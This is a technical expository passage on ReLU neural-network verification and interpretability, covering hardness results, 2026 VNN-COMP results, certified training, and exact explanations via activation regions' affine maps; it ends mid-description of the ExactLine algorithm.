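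NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many individual formulas are easy. The verification competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, described by Ladner and colleagues, has 100 networks with the layout above that encode random formulas with up to 100 variables. In 2026, four verifiers solved all 100 queries. Another verifier, NNV, found a solution for each of the 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove any of the other 50 unsatisfiable.

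### Counting regions is harder still

Listing all activation regions also counts them, and counting solutions is often harder than finding one. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a network's regions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, and for all six definitions of a region.

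It is easy to tell whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region, but this is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. Stargalla and colleagues also show that, under common assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of regions in these deeper networks to within an exponential factor.

### Few inputs do not make it easy

The 3-SAT construction needs one input for each variable, so it doesn't rule out a fast method for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. Enumerating the linear regions is much easier with few inputs. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons has at most about nᵈ regions, which is polynomial in n if d is fixed.

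If the running time is proportional to nᵈ, where n is the number of neurons and d is the number of inputs, doubling n multiplies the time by 32 with five inputs and by 1,024 with ten. A better algorithm might take time proportional to 2ᵈn², so that doubling n would multiply the time by four, however many inputs there are. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in d if it has an algorithm whose running time is at most some function of d, however large, times a power of n that doesn't depend on d.

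*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification probably has no such algorithm. For networks with L layers, counting the output layer, it proves that even a very simple query, whether the output is positive for at least one input, is W[L − 1]-hard in the number of inputs.

The classes W[1], W[2] and so on form a hierarchy of problems that are probably not FPT. A typical problem is to decide whether a logic circuit outputs "true" for some input with exactly k ones. Its level depends on the maximum number of gates with three or more inputs on any path through the circuit. A W[1]-hard problem is not FPT unless FPT equals W[1], which most researchers doubt. Verification is already W[1]-hard for networks with one hidden layer (L = 2), and each additional layer raises the level by one.

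The proof for one hidden layer starts from a graph problem called Multicolored Clique. Each vertex of a graph has one of k colours, and the question is whether the graph contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. Froese and colleagues turn the graph into a network whose number of inputs grows only with k. Limiting the number of inputs was the difficult part, which ordinary NP-hardness proofs don't have to do.

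Even one input is enough for NP-hardness if the network can have any number of layers. To see how so much complexity fits on a line, take the function

t(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2),

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and applying it 30 times gives a function with 2³⁰ linear pieces, over a billion, from only 60 neurons.

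Froese and colleagues also prove the same hardness for approximating a network's maximum to within any fixed factor. An incomplete verifier can compute a valid bound quickly, but under these assumptions no fast method always gives a bound close to the true maximum.

Some related questions do become easier when the network has few inputs. For example, deciding whether a network with a single hidden layer ever gives the same output for two different input vectors is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the number of inputs. With more hidden layers, this question also becomes hard.

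### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Both hardness papers also derive lower bounds on running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^o(n) time, where o(n) grows more slowly than n. Froese and colleagues concluded from it that the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d when the number of layers is fixed. Plain enumeration of the regions would then be essentially optimal.

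The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that beats the supposed limit. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The result has a machine-checked proof, and the algorithm also counts satisfying assignments.

| Result | Assumption it needs | Status |
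|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm answers every verification query | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No polynomial-time algorithm counts regions, even with one hidden layer | #P ≠ FP (counting is not always easy) | Stands |
| Verification is not FPT in the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands |
| Enumerating regions is essentially optimal | ETH | Lost |

The first two results still hold because 2^o(n) can grow faster than any polynomial. For example, 2^√n grows more slowly than 2ⁿ but eventually exceeds n¹⁰⁰. The third result is slightly weaker than before because ETH implies that FPT and W[1] differ, so its refutation removes one reason to believe that they do. The refutation does not show that the two classes are equal.

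The loss of the last result removes an argument against looking for a faster way to verify networks, but it doesn't mean that one exists.

The new algorithms also have no practical effect on verification so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every possibility unless the formula is extremely large. The threshold is 2^(10¹⁰) variables for the version in the main text, and at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses for a version in the appendix. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store such a formula. Szeider did not analyse Anthropic's algorithm.

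### The 2026 competition

Worst-case theory gives little information about how verifiers perform on the networks people want to check. The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition last held in Lisbon in July 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, the regular track had 24 benchmarks, or sets of related queries, with a total of 3,373 queries about 467 networks.

Each team chose one of three types of cloud machine that cost the same to rent. Every query had a time limit, usually set so that a whole benchmark would take at most six hours, and faster answers earned no bonus. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 queries counted as much as one with 1,080.

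| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
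| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the queries. Vibecheck came a close second in its first year. It combines most of the methods described so far, including star sets and branch and bound on a GPU. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

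SuperSimple is a verifier that its developer kept simple to serve as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample with a gradient-based attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if the bounds are too loose. It never splits a query, and it ran without a GPU. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the counterexamples in these benchmarks are easy to find, so the computationally demanding part is proving that none exists.

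The size of the network is a poor guide to difficulty, as these five benchmarks show:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
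| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

PyRAT came third overall, but it solved only a tenth of the queries about the smallest network. Some queries about VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, let only one pixel change, so most of the parameters hardly matter. Other queries let all 150,528 inputs vary.

The percentages also depend on how the designers chose the queries. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, they removed queries that a CROWN-like method could prove immediately, so the remaining queries are harder than average. The transformers also contain functions that are not piecewise linear, such as softmax between layers.

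Results on ACAS Xu show how much the tools have improved. In 2017, Reluplex spent days on a single property and still couldn't prove it for every network. Nine years later, three tools answered all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are almost all +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, and the other nine remain open.

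### Wrong answers and borderline cases

The last column of the results table includes both false claims and counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check. Agate's 955 came mostly from a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. The errors on SoundnessBench are more worrying. This benchmark contains properties that look true because its designers hid the counterexamples from standard attacks. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong or invalid answers on its 60 queries. α,β-CROWN gave one and so lost first place on this benchmark to Vibecheck, even though it solved 59 queries and Vibecheck only 53.

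Many benchmarks can't expose errors of this kind. ACT reported a proof for all 200 transformer queries, far more than any other tool. But the benchmark's designers had removed the queries for which an attack found a counterexample, so a false "proved" would probably go unnoticed. Since ACT gave wrong or invalid answers on ACAS Xu and one other benchmark, its perfect score here is weak evidence that its proofs are correct.

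Rounding makes it harder to decide who is right. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed an error of 10⁻⁶. The more lenient rule accepted more counterexamples, and each one could turn another tool's "proved" into a wrong answer:

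| Tool in 2025 | Wrong answers, exact rule | Wrong answers, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN won under both rules. It solved 2,575 queries in the regular track and had no wrong answers. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place between the two rules.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the input set, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that reported "proved" is wrong. If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of breaking the property, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot be used against other tools.

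Suppose c = 2.00005 in the small network. The lowest score over the box is 0.00005, so class A is correct everywhere. A tool gets ten points whether it reports "proved" or offers (1, 0) as a counterexample. This is generous, but it avoids punishing a tool for a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that even the reference software rounds its results, so the rule makes borderline cases reproducible without settling the exact answer. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to provide proofs that others can check.

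### Unstable neurons

Only unstable neurons loosen a verifier's bounds and require splits, so adding unstable neurons makes a query harder even if the network still computes the same function. In the small network, when x₁ is between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ is between −0.2 and 0.2, both pre-activations lie between 0.3 and 1.2, so both neurons are always on. With c = 2.1, the score is 2.1 − 2x₁, and a single backward pass finds its exact minimum of 0.1.

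Now replace each neuron by two others, using the identity

z = 0.75 + ReLU(z − 0.75) − ReLU(0.75 − z).

The new network gives the same score everywhere in this box, but all four of its neurons are unstable. Relaxing each neuron separately gives a lower bound of −0.1 at best, so the verifier has to split or use a stronger relaxation to prove what was obvious before.

Li and Nguyen's tool Relusplitter makes benchmark networks harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones while preserving the network's function. The 2026 competition used 120 queries from it, some of them unmodified originals. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, PyRAT solved 94, and SuperSimple solved 52.

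### The size of the input set

Larger input sets make more neurons unstable. Around the input (0.75, 0), both neurons of the small network stay on as long as ε is below 0.375. Beyond that, the box crosses both diagonals and both neurons become unstable. In a large network, more neurons become unstable as ε grows, which helps explain why Reluplex's robustness proofs took much longer on larger boxes.

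The competition's MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a robot's vision network still recognises an object when the camera moves by a tiny amount, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Eight tools solved at least 90 of the 100 queries, even though the networks have up to 7.4 million parameters. But the guarantee only covers movements far smaller than any robot would make.

The safeNLP benchmark uses larger sets. Its small networks classify sentences, for instance by recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Each set is the smallest box that contains many rephrased versions of one sentence, each converted to a list of 30 numbers. The network should put every point in the box in the same class.

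The networks have only one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the designers trained them to resist attacks in these boxes. Even so, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 queries and proved the other 418. SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples but proved only 161 of the other 418 properties, so its simple bounds were not enough for more than half of them. Boxes are convenient for verification, but they include much more than the rephrased sentences, so a counterexample may not correspond to any actual sentence.

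An input set can even cover every state a system can be in, if there are few inputs. In the cersyve benchmark, tools check whether safety conditions for a controller hold throughout a state space of two to six dimensions. Three tools solved all 12 queries.

### Training networks to be easier to verify

Training also affects how many neurons are unstable and how loose the bounds are, which is why Tjeng and colleagues could verify one digit-classification network much faster than another with the same architecture.

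Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from the correct answers on the training examples. Two kinds of robust training replace each example by a small box around it:

- Adversarial training runs an attack in the box and uses the loss at the worst input it finds. The true worst loss may be higher, because the attack can miss the worst input.
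- Certified training computes bounds on the scores over the whole box and uses the loss that they allow. The true worst loss cannot be higher, so if this value is low enough, the network is provably robust for that example.

Certified training usually relies on interval bounds because they are fast enough to recompute at every training step. They are very loose at first, but training changes the weights in ways that tighten the bounds.

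This can come at the expense of accuracy. Add a weight w to the small network, so that its score is

s = 2.5 − w(h₁ + h₂),

and let the training adjust only w. Suppose that the whole box should belong to class A, while the point (1.5, 0) outside it belongs to class B. In the box h₁ + h₂ is at most 2, and at the point it is 3. Any w from 0.84 to 1.24 satisfies both requirements, including the original w = 1.

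Interval bounds, however, only show that h₁ + h₂ is at most 4 in the box, so proving class A with them requires w to be below 0.625. The score at (1.5, 0) is then at least 0.625, so the network misclassifies this point. This error occurs only because the bounds used in training are loose. A real network has many more weights to adjust, but training with loose bounds still pushes it towards flatter, simpler functions.

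Newer methods try to reduce this loss. One of them, MTL-IBP, trains on a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the interval loss, and a stronger verifier then does the final proof. Konstantin Kaulen used it to train six image classifiers for a new benchmark in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report the results of checking 10,000 test images per network using α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust.

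| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

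With ε = 2/255, each colour value may change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hardly visible. Ordinary classifiers reach well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and guaranteeing robustness to even this small change lowers accuracy by several percentage points. Training for ε = 8/255 lowers it by another 26 points, and the resulting network misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images.

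Networks produced by certified training can also take a lot of computation to verify. The 2,994 timeouts alone used about 830 hours of computing. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 queries selected from these networks, and Vibecheck solved 33.

The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, 60% against 66%, but more than twice as many undecided images. If all of these were robust, its certified accuracy would be almost 75%, compared with at most 73% for the standard network. The results therefore don't show whether the wide network is more robust or only harder to verify.

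## Explaining a prediction by the affine map of its region

A proof that a classifier's answer holds throughout a box doesn't show which features the answer depends on. The affine map of the input's activation region does show this, and it takes much less computation:

1. Run the network on the input and note which neurons are on.
2. Multiply the layers' weights together, leaving out the neurons that are off, to get the region's map Tx + t.
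3. Read the coefficients in T as feature weights.
4. Write down the region's inequalities, one for each hidden neuron. The weights are exact wherever all of these hold.

The small network with c = 2.5 has different weights in each of its four regions:

| Input | Region | Weights of x₁ and x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | Right | (−2, 0) | 0.9 |
| (0.1, 0.8) | Top | (−1, −1) | 1.6 |
| (0.1, −0.8) | Bottom | (−1, 1) | 1.6 |
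| (−0.8, 0.1) | Left | (0, 0) | 2.5 |

At (0.8, 0.1), raising x₁ by 0.05 lowers the score by exactly 0.1, while x₂ has no effect as long as it stays between −0.8 and 0.8. At (−0.8, 0.1), neither feature has any effect until the input leaves the left-hand triangle.

A program can find the region that contains a given input with little compute, because the input determines the activation pattern. Listing all the regions takes a long time because the program must also find regions that contain none of the supplied inputs.

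Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, built a tool on these steps and tested it on small networks, such as one with hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons. The map reproduced every prediction exactly, because it is the network's own calculation. They also recommend the map for predicting the effect of changing a feature's value, but the answer is exact only if the changed input stays in the same region. In the small network, the map at (−0.8, 0.1) gives the same score when x₁ is raised to 0.8, but the network's score falls from 2.5 to 0.9.

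### OpenBox

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, developed this idea into a method called OpenBox. For a classifier that ends in softmax, they write the prediction in closed form as

F(x) = softmax(Tx + t),

where T has one row of feature weights for each class. They also use the coefficients of the region's inequalities to explain why an input belongs to that region, after removing the redundant ones.

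Two goals for explanations are exactness, which means being mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistency, which means being similar for similar inputs. Inputs in the same region always get identical weights, but similar inputs on opposite sides of a boundary may get different weights.

OpenBox goes through the training examples and computes a new affine map whenever it finds a new activation pattern. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of examples and the number of features. It computes maps only for regions that contain training examples, although Barua and colleagues criticise it for analysing every region. The resulting list of maps is therefore equivalent to the network only on the regions that contain examples, and the program has to add a map when a later input falls outside them.

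Chu and colleagues trained small networks on points in a plane and on pairs of clothing types from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images. To make the explanations easier to read, they also trained a second version of each network in which most weights were zero and none were negative.

| Task | Hidden neurons | Possible patterns | Patterns found | Patterns found in the second version |
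|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
| Ankle boots or bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats or pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

The OpenBox paper compares its method with LIME, a popular method that runs a model on altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. LIME was too slow to process all the test images within 24 hours, so the comparison used 600 images per clothing task.

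- OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly. LIME's fitted models came close for boots and bags but were far off for coats and pullovers, and some of their "probabilities" lay outside the range from 0 to 1.
- For about half of the images, OpenBox gave the same weights to an image and its nearest neighbour. LIME's weights were less consistent for every image.
- Setting the features with the highest weights to zero changed the network's predictions more when OpenBox chose the features.

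The first result follows from the mathematics. The third is more informative because setting pixels to zero can move an image into another region, where the original weights may not apply.

These networks are so small that they are almost linear classifiers. In the second version of the coat and pullover network, one region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images. For boots and bags, one region contained all but 12. The network classified 89.4% of the coats and pullovers in the large region correctly, while logistic regression, which is also a linear classifier, reached 84.7% on all the training images. Chu and colleagues suggest that putting a few difficult images in other regions makes the rest easier to separate. But the large region's map alone would classify at least 88% of all 8,000 images correctly, so the logistic regression was not the best possible linear classifier, and setting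 aside 126 images explains only a small part of the difference.

### Writing out the whole function

With a complete list of regions and maps, the network itself is no longer needed to compute its function. *Tropical geometry* offers a compact way to write such a list. It studies an algebra in which taking the maximum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication. A polynomial then becomes a maximum of affine functions, and a rational function becomes the difference between two such maxima. *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that ReLU networks compute exactly these rational functions. For the small network,

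s = c − max(0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, 2x₁).

Each of the four terms is the largest in one of the triangles. *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* (2024) gives an exact algorithm that recovers each linear region, as a union of polyhedra, from such an expression.

The expression for a large network has too many terms to write out. In *TropEx*, Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021) therefore use data to extract terms. They compared the coefficients in convolutional and fully connected networks and found significant differences in how the two use their regions to generalise.

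Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, instead turn the network into a typed affine decision structure (TADS), which works like a decision tree. Their program goes through the network in order:

1. At an affine layer, it combines the layer with the map it has built so far.
2. At a ReLU neuron, it adds a test of whether the pre-activation, written in terms of the input, is at least 0. One branch keeps the map as it is, and the other sets that neuron's output to 0.
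3. At the end of the network, it stores the finished map as a leaf.

For the small network, the first test is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Both branches then test x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, and the four leaves hold the four maps. The program can merge branches that compute the same function and remove tests whose result is already certain. With Hinz and van de Geer's third neuron, for example, the left-hand triangle would get the test −1 ≥ 0, which always fails.

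Users can compare two networks by subtracting one of these structures from the other. Suppose someone wants to replace the small network with one that has a single hidden neuron and the score c − 2ReLU(x₁). The subtraction shows that the two scores agree throughout the left and right triangles. In the top and bottom triangles, they differ by |x₂| − |x₁|, which is at most 1 in the square.

The size of a typed affine decision structure grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, acknowledge that their method doesn't yet scale as well as leading verifiers. To apply it to handwritten digits, they restrict the structure to a chosen set of inputs and use principal component analysis, which describes each image by a few numbers instead of hundreds of pixels. A proof for the simplified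 images doesn't cover all the original ones, so they also train networks that take the simplified images as input. These networks are only slightly less accurate, and the guarantees for them are reliable. The analysis returns the full set of inputs that violate a property, including the one closest to the original image.

### Explanations over a chosen range

Another way to limit the work is to explain only part of the input space, but completely. In *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, Dethise and Canini (2024) let the user choose a range of inputs and use a mixed-integer solver to find every activation pattern in it, as in region counting. OpenBox, by contrast, can miss a region that contains no training example.

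To account for the features' scales, they also multiply each weight by the width of its feature's range. In the top triangle of the small network, both features have the weight −1. If x₁ can vary by 2 but x₂ only by 0.2, the weights become −2 and −0.2. For a feature without fixed limits, they use its standard deviation instead of the width.

For classifiers, the affine map can be used to explain the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. This avoids a problem with OpenBox, which reads a single class's row of T. Adding the same affine function to every class's score changes all the rows without changing any prediction, so only the differences between rows matter.

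One of Dethise and Canini's examples is Pensieve, a network with hidden layers of 768 and 128 units that chooses the quality of a video stream from 25 inputs. They fixed 23 inputs at their average values and varied the other two, the connection speed and the amount of video already in the buffer. Increasing either input never lowered the chosen quality, which is the desired behavior. However, the network jumped from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second and never chose the available setting of 1,200. These results hold for every point in the range they analyzed, but might differ for other values of the 23 fixed inputs.

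Another test used a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained on a known function of five inputs. In each quarter of the range, the function depends on only some of the inputs. The network's weights mostly reflected this, but in several regions an irrelevant input had a higher weight than a relevant one. Because the weights were exact, these discrepancies showed that the network had learned the function imperfectly. With a sampling method, the explanation might have been wrong instead.

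All their examples took between a few seconds and a few minutes, and network size was a poor predictor of the time. They say the method is unsuitable for image or language models.

They also averaged each feature's weight over all regions, in proportion to the regions' volumes, to choose features for a simpler model. On a credit data set, the 12 features with the highest averages gave a test accuracy of 68.4%, only slightly above the 68.0% for the single best feature and below the 74.0% for all 24. Averages can also be misleading if positive and negative weights cancel. In the small network, the average weight of x₂ is 0, although x₂ affects the score in half of the square.

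### How steep the network gets nearby

A user may only need to know how large the affine map's weights can become near an input, without listing all the regions. The local Lipschitz constant measures this as the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in a given set. For a ReLU network with one output, it equals the size of the weights in the steepest region of the set. If the distance between two inputs is measured as the largest change in any feature, the size of the weights is the sum of their absolute values.

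In the small network, this sum is 0 in the left-hand triangle and 2 in the other three, so the constant is 2. Since the score at (0, 0) is 2.5, it cannot reach 0 within a distance of 1.25. This is the same limit that the exact analysis gave. (To measure how much the weights change, rather than how large they get, one can subtract the input's own affine map from the network first.)

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, compute the constant with a mixed-integer program called LipMIP. Ordinary verification encodes only the forward pass, with a 0–1 variable a for each neuron. LipMIP also encodes the backward pass, which computes the gradient by multiplying by each layer's weights and by the neurons' 0–1 variables. For the small network, the gradient is

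(−a₁ − a₂, −a₁ + a₂),

and the solver looks for the possible values of a₁ and a₂ that maximise the sum of the absolute values. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

The backward pass can give the wrong gradient exactly on a boundary. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is just x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at x = 0 because it sets the slope of ReLU there to 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors cannot occur unless boundaries coincide in unusual ways, and this coincidence has probability zero for random weights.

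LipMIP was compared with faster estimates on two kinds of networks. The first distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s and had three hidden layers of 20 neurons. The second had 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, and used artificial data.

| Method | Guarantee | Digits: time | Digits: error | Artificial data: time | Artificial data: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at random points | lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | 0.30 s | −33% |
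| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | 0% | 39 s | 0% |
| LipMIP without the 0–1 restriction | upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
| LipSDP, based on semidefinite programming | upper bound | 21 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
| Product of the layers' norms | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

Random points missed the steepest regions, so a few gradients are poor evidence that a network is stable around an input. The best fast upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was different for each kind of network. LipMIP also showed that, surprisingly, training with a common penalty on large weights gave a higher constant than training with no penalty. Adversarial training kept the constant lowest.

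Jordan and Dimakis also prove that no fast algorithm can approximate the constant well, but their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. The conclusion should still hold if P ≠ NP, because it relies on a graph problem that Zuckerman proved is hard to approximate under that assumption.

In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) compute an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant and give a test that can show that the bound is exact. Their method cannot directly handle practical networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that computes the same function near the input.

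### Is this more than a gradient?

The weights in the affine map are the gradient of the output, which any deep-learning library can compute. People were already using gradients to explain image classifiers before OpenBox. The region adds inequalities that show how far the gradient remains valid.

At (−0.1, 0), the small network's gradient is (0, 0), which suggests that neither feature matters. The inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 shows that this stops being true if x₁ rises by more than 0.1. Because the gradient is only local, integrated gradients average it along a path.

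The inequalities are much less useful if the region is tiny. Networks with only 30 hidden neurons can have over a hundred million regions, and an image classifier has many more neurons. The weights may then be exact only for changes too small to matter. OpenBox's experiments don't rule this out, because almost all the images were in one region.

A region can also be small for reasons unrelated to the network's behaviour. In the right-hand triangle, both neurons of the small network are on. Replacing each with two neurons that switch at z = 0.75, as Relusplitter does, cuts the triangle into several regions without changing the score there. At (0.9, 0), the weights are still (−2, 0), but the inequalities now guarantee them only where x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both above 0.75.

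*On polytopes*, a critical forum post, gives the more extreme example of a single layer that applies ReLU to each of d inputs separately. This layer has 2ᵈ regions, one for each combination of input signs, or about 10²³⁶ for 784 pixels. It is still easy to understand because each output depends on only one input.

One reply is to group regions that have similar maps. Crossing a boundary usually switches only one neuron, so the weights change only by that neuron's contribution. For example, going from the right-hand triangle to the top one turns neuron 2 off and changes the weights from (−2, 0) to (−1, −1). When a neuron's contribution is small, the two maps are almost the same, and one approximate explanation can cover both regions.

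A verifier can prove a bound on the error of such an explanation. In the small network, the score equals c − x₁ − max(|x₁|, |x₂|), and the maximum lies between 0 and 1 in the square, so the single map c − 0.5 − x₁ is off by at most 0.5. This map is less precise than the four exact maps, but it covers the whole square. For c = 2.5, it is accurate enough to prove that every input in the square belongs to class A.

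### Regions as units of interpretation

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) proposes using groups of neighbouring regions to understand a network's internal representations. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers instead look for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, but a direction's meaning can change when the activations become larger, because later neurons switch on or off. When the activations for a picture of a cougar were made larger, the network classified it as a cheetah.

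Within one region, the network is affine and this cannot happen. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature might correspond to a group of nearby regions with similar maps. They measure the distance between two regions by counting the neurons that differ in their activation patterns. They tested three predictions:

- **Small groups of regions should have a single meaning.** Grouping similar activation patterns in InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 small produced mostly meaningful groups, such as different words for patients in medical trials. However, directions found with a standard method also mostly had a single meaning, so this result doesn't favour regions over directions.
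- **Boundaries should be denser between different classes.** In a trained InceptionV1, there were more boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew in later layers. An untrained network didn't show it.
- **Predictions should change where boundaries are dense.** The evidence supported this only in part. Boundaries were densest when the researchers made the activations smaller, about halfway to zero. When they made the activations larger, the predicted class often changed in places with few boundaries.

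Black and colleagues say they are unsure whether the approach is worth its added complexity. The approach describes the network completely but doesn't yet break it down into features that people can understand separately. GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so its on/off patterns don't mark regions where the network is exactly affine.

Individual boundaries may not matter much, however, because an input can cross many of them while the network's affine map hardly changes. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) found that, in image classifiers of realistic size, the density of regions was an unreliable measure of how nonlinear the network was.

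*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) looked for regions in language models where small changes to the internal activations hardly affect the output. These stable regions appear to be much larger than the polytopes, which fits the idea that many neighbouring polytopes act as one unit, although the evidence for their size is indirect. The pattern was similar in several families of relatively small models, including Pythia and Llama, but not in Gemma. Researchers find stable regions by measuring how the output responds, not by solving inequalities, so an affine map is not guaranteed to be exact across a stable region as it is within a single polytope.

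## Exact analysis along lines and planes

A digit classifier with 784 input pixels has far too many activation regions to list, but many questions concern only a small part of its input space. For example, a user may want to know how the network classifies every image between a clear photo and a foggy version of it. These images lie on the line Q + t(R − Q), where Q and R are the two end images and t runs from 0 to 1, so the network's output along the line depends only on t.

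A line crosses only a tiny share of the regions. The exponent in the layer-by-layer bound on the number of regions is the number of hidden layers times the number of inputs. The number of inputs falls from 784 to one on a line and to two on a plane.

### Following a line through the layers

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, present an algorithm called ExactLine. It takes a network and two end points, and it returns the points on the line where the network may switch from one affine map to another:

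1. Start a list with the points t = 0 and t = 1.
2. Apply the next layer's weights and biases to every point in the list. An affine map turns straight segments into straight segments, so this step adds no points.
3. Compare each pair of neighbouring points. If a neuron's pre-activation is a at one point and b at the next, with opposite signs, it is 0 at a fraction −a/(b − a) of the way between them. Insert a new point there.
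4. Apply ReLU to all the points, keep them sorted by t, and go back to step 2 for the next layer.

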